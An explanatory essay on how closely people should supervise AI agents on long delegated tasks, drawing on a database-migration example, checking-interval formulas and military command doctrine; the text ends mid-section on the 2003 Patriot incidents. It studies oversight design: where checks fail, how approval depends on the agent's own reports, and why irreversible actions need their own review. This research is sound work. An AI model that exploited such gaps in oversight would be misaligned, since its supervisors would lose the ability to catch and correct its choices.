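# Matching human oversight to the decision horizon of delegated AI tasks

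## What does matching oversight to a decision's horizon mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) samples nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's Claude models. Software engineering accounts for almost half of these actions, and customer service, sales and finance for at most a few percent each.

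Matching oversight to a decision's horizon means that how closely a person looks at a decision should depend on how far its consequences reach and how hard they are to correct. People who give an agent a long task can't approve every step without losing most of the benefit of having an agent, so they have to choose which decisions to make themselves. A common answer is that people should decide what to do and why, and leave the agent to decide how. Matching oversight to the horizon refines that answer, or possibly competes with it.

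*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as not only splitting up work but also assigning authority and responsibility, and therefore accountability for the outcome. The supervisor is the person or group of people who delegates the task and answers for it. The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied such arrangements as "supervisory control", which *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares to managing staff. A person gives general directions, and a computer turns them into detailed actions and reports back in summary. The supervisor plans, instructs, monitors, intervenes and learns, in loops of different lengths. Small adjustments happen almost at once, while lessons from one job reach the plan for the next only after a long delay.

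### A weekend's work

Suppose a firm wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The head of operations gives the job to an agent on Friday evening and needs the new system running on Monday morning.

Whether to move at all is a strategic decision. Strategic decisions settle what to pursue, why, within which limits, and what counts as done. The firm's managers have decided to move because the old software is losing its maker's support, to keep all customer data on the firm's own servers, and to consider the job finished when every record opens correctly in the new system. Tactical decisions settle how to carry out a goal that someone has already set, such as the sequence in which the agent copies the tables. Customers have to go in before orders because each order refers to a customer, and managers don't need to be involved in that decision.

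Before it copies anything, though, the agent has to choose a data layout, or "schema", which sets which tables exist, which facts each one holds, and how they refer to one another. Suppose it gives each customer one postal address. The choice takes a few minutes and looks like part of the "how". Everything works on Monday, but in spring a large client asks for goods at one site and invoices at another. By then the billing program, the warehouse labels and a dozen reports are all built around a single address. The firm can still change the layout, but only by changing everything that depends on it, so it may well put up with the layout for years instead.

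The layout is tactical by the definitions above because it is a way of carrying out the move, but it belongs with the decision to move if judged by its effect on the firm.

"Strategic" and "tactical" are relative terms, which is part of the trouble. Drawing on the engineer Jens Rasmussen's work with a colleague, Sheridan and Hennessy describe control as a series of levels, where the reasons for a decision lie one level up and the means of carrying it out lie one level down. The head of operations treats the layout as a means to an end, while the programmer who has to write next year's billing software treats it as a fixed fact about what the firm can do.

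*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar philosophical distinction between proximal reasons, which are narrow and close to an action (send this draft, brake now), and distal reasons, which are the plans, values and commitments behind it. A self-driving car can brake, merge and yield impeccably and still fail the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Handling individual actions well is therefore weak evidence that an agent is serving the larger plan. But this distinction classifies reasons, while the database case is about how long consequences last. The agent may have chosen a single address for the most proximal of reasons, such as the old database having only one address column, but the consequences still last for years.

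### Three lengths of time

The decision horizon is how far ahead a decision's consequences reach before people can see and correct them. A wrong table order produces an error message within minutes and takes a few more minutes to fix. The single address causes no error until a client complains, and by then correcting it is expensive. Deleting the old database on Sunday night takes seconds, but if the new copy turns out to be incomplete, the missing records are gone. The deletion is therefore an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost.

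People often confuse the decision horizon with two other lengths of time. One is how long the task would take a skilled person. The research organisation METR uses this measure to rate AI models, defining a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The figure expresses how hard a task is, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states explicitly that it is not the time an agent can act alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

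The other is run time: how long an agent works, by the clock, before it stops or a person steps in. Anthropic measured this for Claude Code, its programming agent. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, the length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. METR's estimate for one of the Claude models of that period was nearly five hours of human work, and Anthropic warns against comparing the two numbers directly, since METR tested models with no person interrupting and no real consequences, and counted human hours. (The run times are from the start of 2026 and have probably grown.)

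For the database, the three lengths might be three weeks of an engineer's time, thirty hours of run time, and eight years of using the layout. The last doesn't depend on the first two, so a faster agent shortens the run time without changing how long the layout stays in use. A faster agent also makes more choices per hour, so a supervisor who checks every two hours has more to review each time, and the most important choice may have taken the agent ninety seconds.

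Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a longer time horizon is evidence of what a model can do, but doesn't show how long a supervisor can safely leave the agent unattended. For human employees, that period is closer to what management researchers call the time-span of discretion, the longest a subordinate works on their own judgment before a superior reviews the result.

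### Where a person can step in

A supervisor can act on delegated work at roughly six points, and each gives a different view of it. For the database move they look like this:

| Point | What the supervisor sees | What the supervisor is likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the goal | The purpose, the limits, the test for being finished | Choices that come up only once work begins |
| Approving the plan | The intended stages, and any option the plan spells out | The single address, if the plan says only "create the new tables"; a slip in one command |
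| Approving an action | One command, such as the deletion of the old database | How that command fits with several hundred others |
| Watching | Commands and the agent's stated reasoning as they scroll past | Anything that goes by too fast; reasons the agent does not state |
| Interrupting | The half-finished state of the move | Whatever the agent has already done beyond repair |
| Reviewing the result | A working database and the tests it passes | Layouts the agent could have chosen instead |

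In plan approval, a person accepts, changes or rejects the agent's plan before work begins. In action approval, the person accepts or rejects a single action before the agent takes it. A checkpoint is a set point where work stops for review, for example after the agent drafts the layout and before it copies the first record.

More detail does not automatically give the supervisor more control. Zhu and Cai observe that a supervisor who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command, while one who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. They also point out that if the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person is merely notified and cannot control the outcome.

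In practice people use these points unevenly. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, twelve of them at one large company. The developers seldom watched their agents live, and instead put their effort into instructions beforehand, joint planning, and review of the finished code. The researchers suspect that watching mattered little because the developers had already cut the work into small pieces, which the agents finished quickly. That explanation applies less to a weekend-long migration. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it, and hours later made a different one elsewhere. If the layout comes about that way, there may be no single moment when anyone could have approved it. Another developer found that an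 agent did not get back on track after a mid-run correction, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, which loses far more work on Sunday afternoon than ten minutes into the run.

Another option is to shorten the horizon. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that systems prefer reversible actions, such as drafts, dry runs and deletions that go to a recycle bin first. Keeping the old database for a month makes Sunday night's deletion harmless. Such measures help much less with the layout. A dry run on Saturday can show that every record loads, but not whether the layout will suit the client who arrives in spring.

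Only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but this does not by itself show that a person could safely review just those actions and let the rest go. Claude did the classifying, and it judged each action in isolation. A command that creates a table with one address column would presumably count as reversible because it is easy to undo when it runs, even though it becomes harder to undo as later work builds on the table.

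### People keep strategy, agents execute

Under the proposal, people make the strategic decisions and agents make the tactical ones. The supervisor sets the purpose, the limits and the test for success, may approve a plan, and then intervenes only if something crosses a limit.

One reason to match oversight to a decision's horizon is that it saves human attention, which is scarce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It asks instead for human decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers set according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can also erode the autonomy that made the agent worth deploying. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), reviewers can do a worse job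 when they face too many requests or have too little time for each. Some of this move away from step-by-step approval has already happened. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and thinks the gap is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Baum and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message defeats the purpose of the agent. But if the leader only reviews the overall pattern occasionally, a confidential result may reach a journalist before the pattern is visible. The remaining option is for the leader to set the terms in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, and to revise them after looking at what happened.

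The second attraction is that a human remains responsible. On the same account, whoever sets those terms had the chance to take precautions, so they must answer for what the agent does even when they are not at fault. Keeping control of strategy gives that person something substantial to answer for. The head of operations can explain to customers why the firm moved their records and which limits it imposed, but could not sensibly explain several thousand commands they never saw.

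However, if the head of operations is answerable regardless of fault, they are answerable for the layout too, even though they may not have known there was a layout to choose. The division into strategy and tactics sorts decisions by subject, separating what to do and why from how to do it. The need for oversight seems to depend instead on how long the consequences last before anyone can see and correct them. The two orderings often agree, which is why the proposal sounds obvious. It is unclear whether they agree often enough, and whether the boundary between strategy and tactics stays fixed once an agent has made a few hundred small choices, each harmless alone, that together commit the firm to something.

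The database layout was arguably a strategic decision all along, which the firm should have reserved, and an experienced engineer would have said so on Friday. But reserving such decisions requires the supervisor to list the far-reaching technical choices before work begins, and in an unfamiliar task people often discover those choices only by doing the work. The firm could instead tell the agent to stop whenever it meets a decision with a long horizon, but then the agent judges which decisions are strategic, and the supervisor sees only the ones the agent recognises.

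## How often should a supervisor check delegated work?

A supervisor who can't list the far-reaching choices in advance can still stop the work now and then to check it. Managers have always had to decide how long to leave people alone, and in the 1950s the psychologist Elliott Jaques tried to turn that length of time into a measurement.

### Jaques and the time-span of discretion

Jaques was a consultant to Glacier Metals, a British maker of metal parts, where staff kept quarrelling over pay differences. He gave up on the firm's job-evaluation scheme and proposed ranking every job by a single number, its time-span of discretion. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Crossman and Baker, 1969) reconstructs his reasoning. Nobody can directly measure how much a job leaves to judgment, but managers and subordinates both think of discretion as the absence of checks and interventions, and an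 analyst can measure how long a subordinate works without them.

In the later version of the method, the analyst asks a manager which tasks a subordinate has, when each one starts and when it is due. The longest task sets the time-span for the whole job. Routine work often has no due date, so the analyst asks how long slightly poor work could continue before the manager noticed. For example, a clerk who should check 30 to 35 invoices a day might slip to 28 or 29. After two weeks the clerk is 10 to 20 invoices behind, which the manager might just notice, and after about four weeks the manager is sure enough to say something. The time-span is four weeks, even if the manager walks past the clerk's desk every morning. Looking in on unfinished work doesn't count as a review because, in Jaques's view, managers can judge discretion only by its results. Laner and colleagues found the same in their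 interviews.

A time-span of discretion is therefore a poor guide to how often a manager should check the work. It is closer to the longest that bad judgment can go uncorrected.

Jaques argued that jobs in any hierarchy fall into natural bands, or strata, and that an organisation works best with one level of management in each. If two levels share a stratum, people bypass one of them or aren't sure who their real boss is. In *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations*, Worth and Brooks (1983) tested the bands on US Army and Coast Guard commanders. They asked for the longest task a superior gave a subordinate commander to carry out at the subordinate's own discretion.

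| Stratum | Longest task | Army equivalent | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Under 3 months | Non-commissioned officers | Not asked |
| II | 3 months to 1 year | Company | 3 months |
| III | 1 to 2 years | Battalion | 1 year |
| IV | 2 to 5 years | Brigade | 2 years |
| V | 5 to 10 years | Division | Not asked |
| VI | 10 to 20 years | Corps | Not asked |
| VII | Over 20 years | Army | Not asked |

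Each answer falls within its band, but at the very bottom, and Worth and Brooks describe their work as a pilot that cannot establish a finding. The longest task they found at company level was the quarterly management of a fund for supplies, and the other tasks ran for two or three weeks. Commanders admitted that their longest tasks weighed on them less than things like tank gunnery and weapons qualification. Spans got shorter as tasks came closer to combat. Superiors believed they were granting longer spans than their subordinates felt they had, since orders from further up had already fixed much of the calendar.

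Laner and colleagues had found a similar problem in industry. They tested the technique for 18 months in plants around San Francisco and objected that it depends on one extreme value. Jaques had credited a plant manager with tasks of two, three and five years, but these were all planning or construction projects peripheral to the job. Running the plant involved nothing longer than about 18 months, so an analyst who never heard about the five-year project would be wrong by 70%. Different analysts also got different values for the same jobs, especially low in the hierarchy, and Glacier's wage earners refused to let the method set their pay. Laner and colleagues still thought it was the only measure available for senior posts.

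Crossman's alternative was to measure the resources, valued in money, that a subordinate can commit before the manager checks: the subordinate's own time, other people's time, equipment and supplies. This measure suits AI agents better than elapsed time. The agent in the database example has less than three days to finish, a much shorter time-span than the invoice clerk's, but it commits the firm to a database layout for years.

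### Levels of supervision as feedback loops

Laner and colleagues also mention a model that treats an organisation as a set of nested feedback loops. A feedback loop, such as a thermostat, compares a result with a target and corrects the difference. In the model, a foreman corrects machine operators and a plant manager corrects the foreman. Each loop has its own delay and strength of correction, and the model links both to the time-spans measured at each level.

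Crossman's *Manual control models of industrial management* (1971) explains why the higher loops run more slowly. In this model, managers check the plant at intervals, predict what will happen next, and adjust. The right interval depends on how quickly the plant changes. Each level also works from totals of the figures below it, which smooths out fluctuations. A factory's monthly output changes more slowly than one machine's hourly output, so a person who sees only the monthly figure can check less often without missing much.

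This is probably the best theoretical case for letting people at the strategic level check rarely, but it only works for quantities that average out, such as the pace of work, where a slow Tuesday can make up for a fast Monday. A layout with one address per customer doesn't average out, and the number of records copied would look perfect all weekend even if the layout was wrong.

### The sampling theory of monitoring

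The sampling theorem in communications engineering is an exact version of the idea that things that change faster need more frequent checks. If the fastest component of a signal goes through W cycles a second, 2W evenly spaced readings a second are enough to reconstruct the whole signal. For example, a temperature that never cycles faster than once every ten minutes needs a reading every five minutes.

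Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, applied the theorem to people watching instruments, with aircraft and spacecraft in mind. They assumed that a person attends to one dial at a time. Each dial then takes up a share of that person's time:

share = 2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C)

Here A is the typical size of the signal's swings, E is the error the observer can tolerate, K is the time needed to absorb one bit of information, and C is the fixed time for moving the eyes and settling on the dial. The workload is the sum of all the dials' shares. If it is more than one, nobody can keep up. Even below that, a dial sometimes has to wait while the observer looks at another, and a fault can appear and disappear in the meantime.

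Senders and colleagues recognised that people monitoring instruments mostly check that a reading is within its limits, and seldom want to reconstruct the signal. They should look again once the chance that the reading has left its limits gets too high, a threshold that depends on how burdensome checking is and how harmful a miss would be. They should therefore look again sooner if the last reading was near a limit. The researchers' experiments supported the simple theory of how often and how long people look at each dial, but they described their more elaborate models as untested.

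*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for finding the interval between readings that yields the highest payoff. The supervisor reads a process at intervals and resets the controls each time, using the best information available. To value a reading in advance, the supervisor uses a Bayesian method, which considers everything the reading might reveal, works out how much better the next decision would be in each case, and averages over the possibilities. By this standard, a check has no value if the supervisor would approve the work whatever the check showed.

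People don't necessarily choose the best checking interval, even when it can be calculated. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had subjects predict a randomly wandering signal and penalized both readings and errors. The subjects tended to avoid long intervals even when these were optimal. Predicting a laboratory signal is very different from supervising a weekend of programming, but this is some evidence that cautious supervisors check more often than is worthwhile, at least when checking is their only job.

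### A worked interval

A simple rule can illustrate how to balance the effort of checking against the damage from errors. The rule is not a published result, but it adapts a formula that John Young published in 1974 for long computer calculations. A computer that might crash has to save its state periodically. Each save takes time, but waiting longer between saves means losing more work in a crash. To find the approximate best interval between saves, Young's formula multiplies the time a save takes by the average time between crashes, doubles the result, and takes the square root.

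For delegated work, replace the save with a check, and the crash with an error that spoils whatever the agent does after it. Let a check cost c hours, let the agent make such errors at a rate of λ per hour of work, and let τ be the number of hours between checks. The supervisor makes 1/τ checks per hour of work, at a cost of c/τ. An error falls, on average, halfway through an interval and spoils the remaining half, so errors cost λτ/2 per hour. The total is

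c/τ + λτ/2

Setting its derivative, −c/τ² + λ/2, to zero gives

τ = √(2c/λ)

The failure rate, λ, can be estimated from the agent's 50% time horizon, T. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, with T as the half-life, so λ = ln 2 / T, or about 0.69/T. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

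Suppose a check takes a quarter of an hour. If the agent has a one-hour horizon, about what METR measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the rule gives a check every 51 minutes. If the agent has a 27-hour horizon, the rule gives one every 4.4 hours. The horizon is 27 times as long but the interval is only about five times as long, because of the square root. The supervisor gains in another way too: checks and spoiled work together cost about 35 minutes for every hour of the weaker agent's work, and about 7 minutes for the stronger one's. (The formula treats errors as rare within an interval, which is a stretch for the weaker agent. Without that approximation the intervals are 46 minutes and 4.3 hours.)

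All of these intervals are in human working time. An agent that works five times as fast as a person does 4.4 hours of work in 53 minutes of clock time. If each check takes 15 minutes, one supervisor could keep up with three such agents, though the agents would sometimes have to wait in a queue, like Senders's dials.

The exact interval doesn't matter much. Checking twice as often as the rule recommends, or half as often, raises the combined loss from checking and spoiled work by only 25%, so the caution that Sheridan and Rouse observed may add fairly little to that loss. The value of the supervisor's time relative to the agent's matters more. The rule counts an hour of spoiled agent work as equal to an hour of the supervisor's time. If the spoiled hour counts for only a tenth as much, the recommended interval rises from 4.4 hours to 14.

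### Testing the assumptions

The rule also assumes a constant failure rate, errors that are visible at the check, and work that the agent can redo. Some departures from these assumptions just change the number:

| Change to the rule | 1-hour horizon | 27-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Failure rate taken from the 80% horizon | 40 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Supervisor discards the whole interval after an error | 36 minutes | 3.1 hours |
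| Each check catches only half the errors | 29 minutes | 2.5 hours |

Ord claimed only that the data gave no good reason to assume anything more complicated than a constant failure rate. An exponential curve, which has one free parameter, fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. However, a constant rate implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. If the ratio is five, agents fail about 60% more often over the first stretch of a task than the half-life implies. That early rate matters to a supervisor who checks every few hours, so the table includes it.

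Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes a 2026 analysis in which Ord concludes that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. If so, a supervisor should check early and then space the checks out. But Zhao proves that the success curves can't establish a falling rate either, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might fail once an hour, on average, on half of its tasks and once every ten hours on the other half, with a constant rate in each. It would complete 64% of one-hour tasks and 34% of four-hour tasks, but a single constant rate based on the one-hour result would predict only 16% for four-hour tasks. The failure rate would appear to fall with task length, although the agent doesn't become more reliable during any task.

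Running the same task several times is more informative because it shows how much failures depend on the task. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls, and for some of the strongest models it appeared to rise. This interpretation assumes that the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task, so Zhao tested that assumption.

A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps. For both models, the largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen the second half as a new task, starting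 from the correct midpoint value, its error rate returned to about the level of the short task.

These are toy problems with small models, and agents on real projects may behave differently. If they behave the same way, the formula leaves out a benefit of checking. Besides catching earlier errors, a check can make later ones less likely by giving the agent a verified intermediate result and a fresh start. This would favour somewhat shorter intervals between checks, and splitting a long job into separate tasks rather than reading along during one long run.

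The formula also assumes that the supervisor sees an error at the next check and can tell where it began. A supervisor who can't tell where it began has to discard all the work done since the last check. If a check catches only half the errors, as may happen when the reviewer is tired or hurried, an error lasts on average until the second check and spoils three times as much work. Both problems are reasons to check more often.

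Checking more often doesn't help with errors that no check can reveal yet. METR scores its tasks automatically, so a failure rate based on its horizons only includes failures that a test can detect. The database layout with a single customer address would pass such tests. Laner and colleagues found that managers mostly learn about poor judgment indirectly, when a customer complains or another department reports a delay, and the firm would learn about the flaw in its layout the same way. By then, everything people had built on the layout would be spoiled, however often the head of operations had checked it on Saturday.

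### Actions that nobody can undo

The formula does not account for the harm from irreversible actions. The term λτ/2 covers only the cost of redoing work, and nobody can redo the copying once the old database is gone. Suppose the agent takes harmful irreversible actions at a rate of μ per hour, and each causes a loss of L. These actions add μL to the hourly cost. Since μL does not depend on τ, shortening the interval does not reduce this loss, and the loss does not change the best interval. The sampling theorem does not cover such actions either, because it applies only to signals with a highest frequency. A sudden jump from one state to another has none, so no rate of readings is high enough.

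Regular checks can help a little by catching the underlying fault in time. If the head of operations notices on Saturday that some records failed to copy, Sunday's deletion does no harm. But regular checks will miss a fault that appears after the last one, so the deletion needs its own check immediately beforehand, however frequent the regular checks are.

Such a check is worth making if the size of the loss, multiplied by the chance that the check prevents it, is greater than the work the check takes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the copy is incomplete, and a quarter-hour check would certainly reveal it. The check is then worth making if the loss is equivalent to more than 25 hours of work. Permanently losing customer records would almost certainly be a larger loss than that for a firm. By the same calculation, approving every action is wasteful, because a quarter-hour check on a command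 that takes two minutes to reverse uses more time than the worst outcome would.

A check on the layout is harder to schedule because the layout becomes irreversible gradually, as later work builds on it. A supervisor who follows the 4.4-hour rule might first see the layout after the agent has already copied half the records. The check should happen before the copying starts, and neither the agent's time horizon nor the effort of checking determines when that is.

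## How do armed forces divide strategy from tactics?

Armed forces have long had to settle which decisions belong to headquarters and which to the people on the spot. Many of those decisions are irreversible, and the enemy regularly ruins the plan. Armed forces sort decisions into three levels. At the strategic level, governments and senior commanders decide what a war is for and what to commit to it. At the operational level, commanders arrange battles, movements and supplies into a campaign that serves the strategic aim. At the tactical level, units fight particular engagements. In the Second World War, the Allied decision to defeat Germany before Japan was strategic, the choice of Normandy for the 1944 landings was operational, and the capture of one gun position above a beach was tactical.

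A mission's level depends on the effect the commander wants, not on the rank or equipment of the people who carry it out. The same aircraft with the same bomb can attack a tank to help one company or a leader's bunker to end the war. US doctrine therefore sets no fixed boundaries between the levels.

The database layout from the weekend migration is tactical by definition but has far-reaching effects, so it fits the operational level fairly well. An army would have a staff officer to make decisions like that. The firm has no one in that role, only a head of operations who thinks about the purpose and an agent that is already creating tables.

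### Mission command

Napoleon's defeat of Prussia in 1806 convinced Prussian reformers that officers who wait for orders lose to those who act. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, built a system on that lesson. His armies travelled by rail along separate routes and were too spread out for one person to direct. In his instructions of 1869, Moltke advised commanders to order no more than was strictly necessary and to avoid planning beyond the situations they could foresee. *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, published in *Small Wars Journal*, reprints a passage on the same idea, in which higher headquarters give shorter and more general orders and each level below adds only the precision it needs. The name *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", came into use in the 1890s.

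Moltke advised commanders to limit the detail of their orders to what they could foresee. A headquarters that can foresee only two days ahead should not fix the third day's movements, even if it has the authority.

The modern American version is "mission command". The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) bases it on competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A mission order states the result the commander wants and leaves the method open as far as possible. Commanders can still exercise closer control when necessary, such as when several units have to cross the same bridge on the same night.

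Commander's intent is a short statement that subordinates follow when the plan no longer fits. It has three parts:

- The purpose is the reason for the operation, including how it helps the larger campaign.
- The key tasks are things the force has to accomplish whichever plan it follows.
- The end state describes how the commander wants the enemy, the ground, the civilians and the commander's own force to stand when the operation is over.

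Suppose a company is ordered to seize a bridge by dawn so that the division can cross the river, but it finds the bridge destroyed. An officer who knows the purpose of the order can look for a ford, while one who knows only the task can just report failure. The Army wants people two levels below the commander to understand the intent because they may be the ones who discover that the task can't be done.

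By this standard, the head of operations never gave the agent a proper intent. "Every record opens correctly in the new system" is a test of whether the task is finished. A statement that billing and deliveries will run on the new database for the next ten years would have been closer to an end state, and might have given the agent a reason to question a layout with one address per customer. The head of operations could have written that in one sentence without knowing what a schema is.

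Commanders use two kinds of brief to check whether subordinates have understood an order. In a confirmation brief, right after receiving the order, subordinates explain the intent and their tasks in their own words. In a back-brief, after they have had time to plan, they explain how they mean to carry out the mission. Plan approval for AI agents resembles the back-brief. The confirmation brief probably transfers less well, because a lieutenant who has misunderstood an order usually struggles to restate it, while language models restate instructions fluently whether or not they will act on them sensibly. A back-brief reveals more because it shows the agent's choices, provided it is detailed enough to mention the address column.

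Commanders also list in advance the information they must receive immediately because it bears on a decision they have kept for themselves. This partly solves the problem of reserving far-reaching choices before anyone knows what they are. A commander who can't list the choices may still be able to list events that must be reported, such as a move by the enemy reserve. For the migration, a similar instruction might be "tell me before settling anything that other programs will read".

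### The Air Force formula

Air forces have kept more control at the top than armies have, because aircraft are scarce, fast and able to reach any part of a theatre. For over 45 years the US Air Force described its approach as "centralized control, decentralized execution". In 2021 it changed this to "centralized command, distributed control, decentralized execution". The Mitchell Institute's *Applying Centralized Command, Distributed Control, and Decentralized Execution to Modern Air Operations* (2023) explains that the revision separates the authority to command from the function of control, which the old wording had combined. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1, The Air Force* now lists mission command among the tenets of airpower. The service's *Mission Command* calls for airmen to train to plan and carry out missions while cut off from higher decision-makers.

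Command here covers who has authority over the force and what its goals and priorities are. Control means directing operations as they unfold, and it is disrupted most when an enemy jams the radio or destroys the headquarters.

The Battle of Britain in 1940 is an example of this arrangement. Fighter Command's headquarters combined radar reports into one picture of the sky and passed it down. Regional groups decided which squadrons to send up, and sector controllers steered them by radio. The formation leader took over after seeing the enemy and calling "Tally-ho". Each handover gave control to the person with the best information for the next few minutes, and everyone worked from the same picture. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) uses that battle and the 1944 invasion of Normandy to argue for sharing information closely while spreading out decisions. It also concedes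 that practice still falls well short of the doctrine.

### What an AI agent can bring to it

Mission command relies on shared training and mutual trust between superiors and subordinates, and on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders and are accountable for their actions. An AI agent can meet some of these conditions.

An AI agent has plenty of general competence, and copies of one model have more in common than any group of lieutenants. A supervisor can therefore learn an agent's habits from thousands of earlier jobs, though a new version of the model may make that experience obsolete. But if an order is unclear, ten copies of an agent may well make the same mistake, whereas ten lieutenants would probably misread it in different ways and someone would notice the disagreement.

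It is harder to assess whether an agent understands the purpose of its task. Officers fill gaps in an order by drawing on years in the same schools and units, and they know what their commander would never accept. An agent has only what the supervisor wrote down and general knowledge of how firms work. That may be enough to find another method when the planned one fails, but it is less likely to include the sales director's hope of winning clients with several sites.

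Trust in an army also means that subordinates can report bad news without ruining their careers. An AI agent has no career to protect, so in principle it should be easier to get honest reports from one. Supervisors still need to test whether its reports are honest and should base their trust on the results.

An AI agent can't answer for its acts. An officer who departs from an order to serve its purpose may have to justify that choice to a superior or a court martial. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement in which the Pentagon places responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool on the human operator and the chain of command, and none on the software. That is sensible, but it separates discretion from accountability, and mission command depends on the same person having both. This separation seems a good reason to allow an agent less freedom than an equally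 skilled human subordinate, at least with irreversible actions.

### The strategic corporal and the tactical general

In *The Strategic Corporal* (1999), Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, described how a small tactical decision can have strategic effects. In his invented example, a corporal leads a squad in an African city where the Marines are handing out food. Armed factions close in while a television crew films. Whatever the corporal does in the next few minutes may affect the whole mission and American policy. A real case followed a few years later, when photographs of low-ranking American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib damaged the US position throughout the Iraq war.

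Krulak proposed preparing corporals better and trusting them more. Sending such decisions up to headquarters wouldn't work, because nobody knows beforehand which of several thousand corporals will face one, and the moment passes before headquarters can answer. An agent that fixes the address column is in the corporal's position, except that the corporal can tell from the cameras that his decision may have wider consequences.

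Peter Singer, a scholar of military technology, described the opposite failure in *Tactical Generals* (2009). Live video from drones lets senior commanders watch junior commanders' operations as they happen. In one of Singer's examples, a four-star general watched a compound in Afghanistan for two hours, concluded it was a legitimate target, ordered the strike, and then chose the size of the bomb. In another, four generals told a battalion commander in Iraq where to put his units during a battle.

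The general in the first story may have made a good decision. He was answerable for the strike and had taken the time to look. But he could have spent those two hours on work that only a general could do, and juniors whose superiors keep stepping in learn to wait for them. Superiors have long been tempted to use technology to step in. Moltke reportedly pitied any commander whose superiors could direct him by telegraph.

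Armed forces sometimes avoid both failures by reserving decisions for senior officials according to likely harm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, as Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* that July. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and the secretary approved all of them, but the requirement may have discouraged commanders from proposing deadlier ones. It also depended entirely on the estimates of civilian deaths that subordinates supplied.

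### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, an advanced system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. Its crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the crew's reports with Aegis's recorded data. The airliner had climbed steadily along a recognised air route, and its transponder had been sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending and gaining speed. Fogarty attributed this to stress, fixation on the task and the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first learning that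 the aircraft might be a threat.

The captain of the *Vincennes* told his superior, the task force commander, that he intended to engage the aircraft, and the commander agreed on condition that the ship issue warnings first. The commander was approving a single irreversible action, was asked before it happened, and had the authority to refuse, but he didn't catch the mistake because he knew only what the ship had reported. An approval step adds a safeguard only if the approver has some information that doesn't come from the person asking.

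Decisions with longer horizons had also narrowed the captain's choices. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, the Navy stressed to captains their duty to defend their ships in time. That guidance was reasonable after the attack, but in July 1988 it made a captain with bad information more likely to shoot.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

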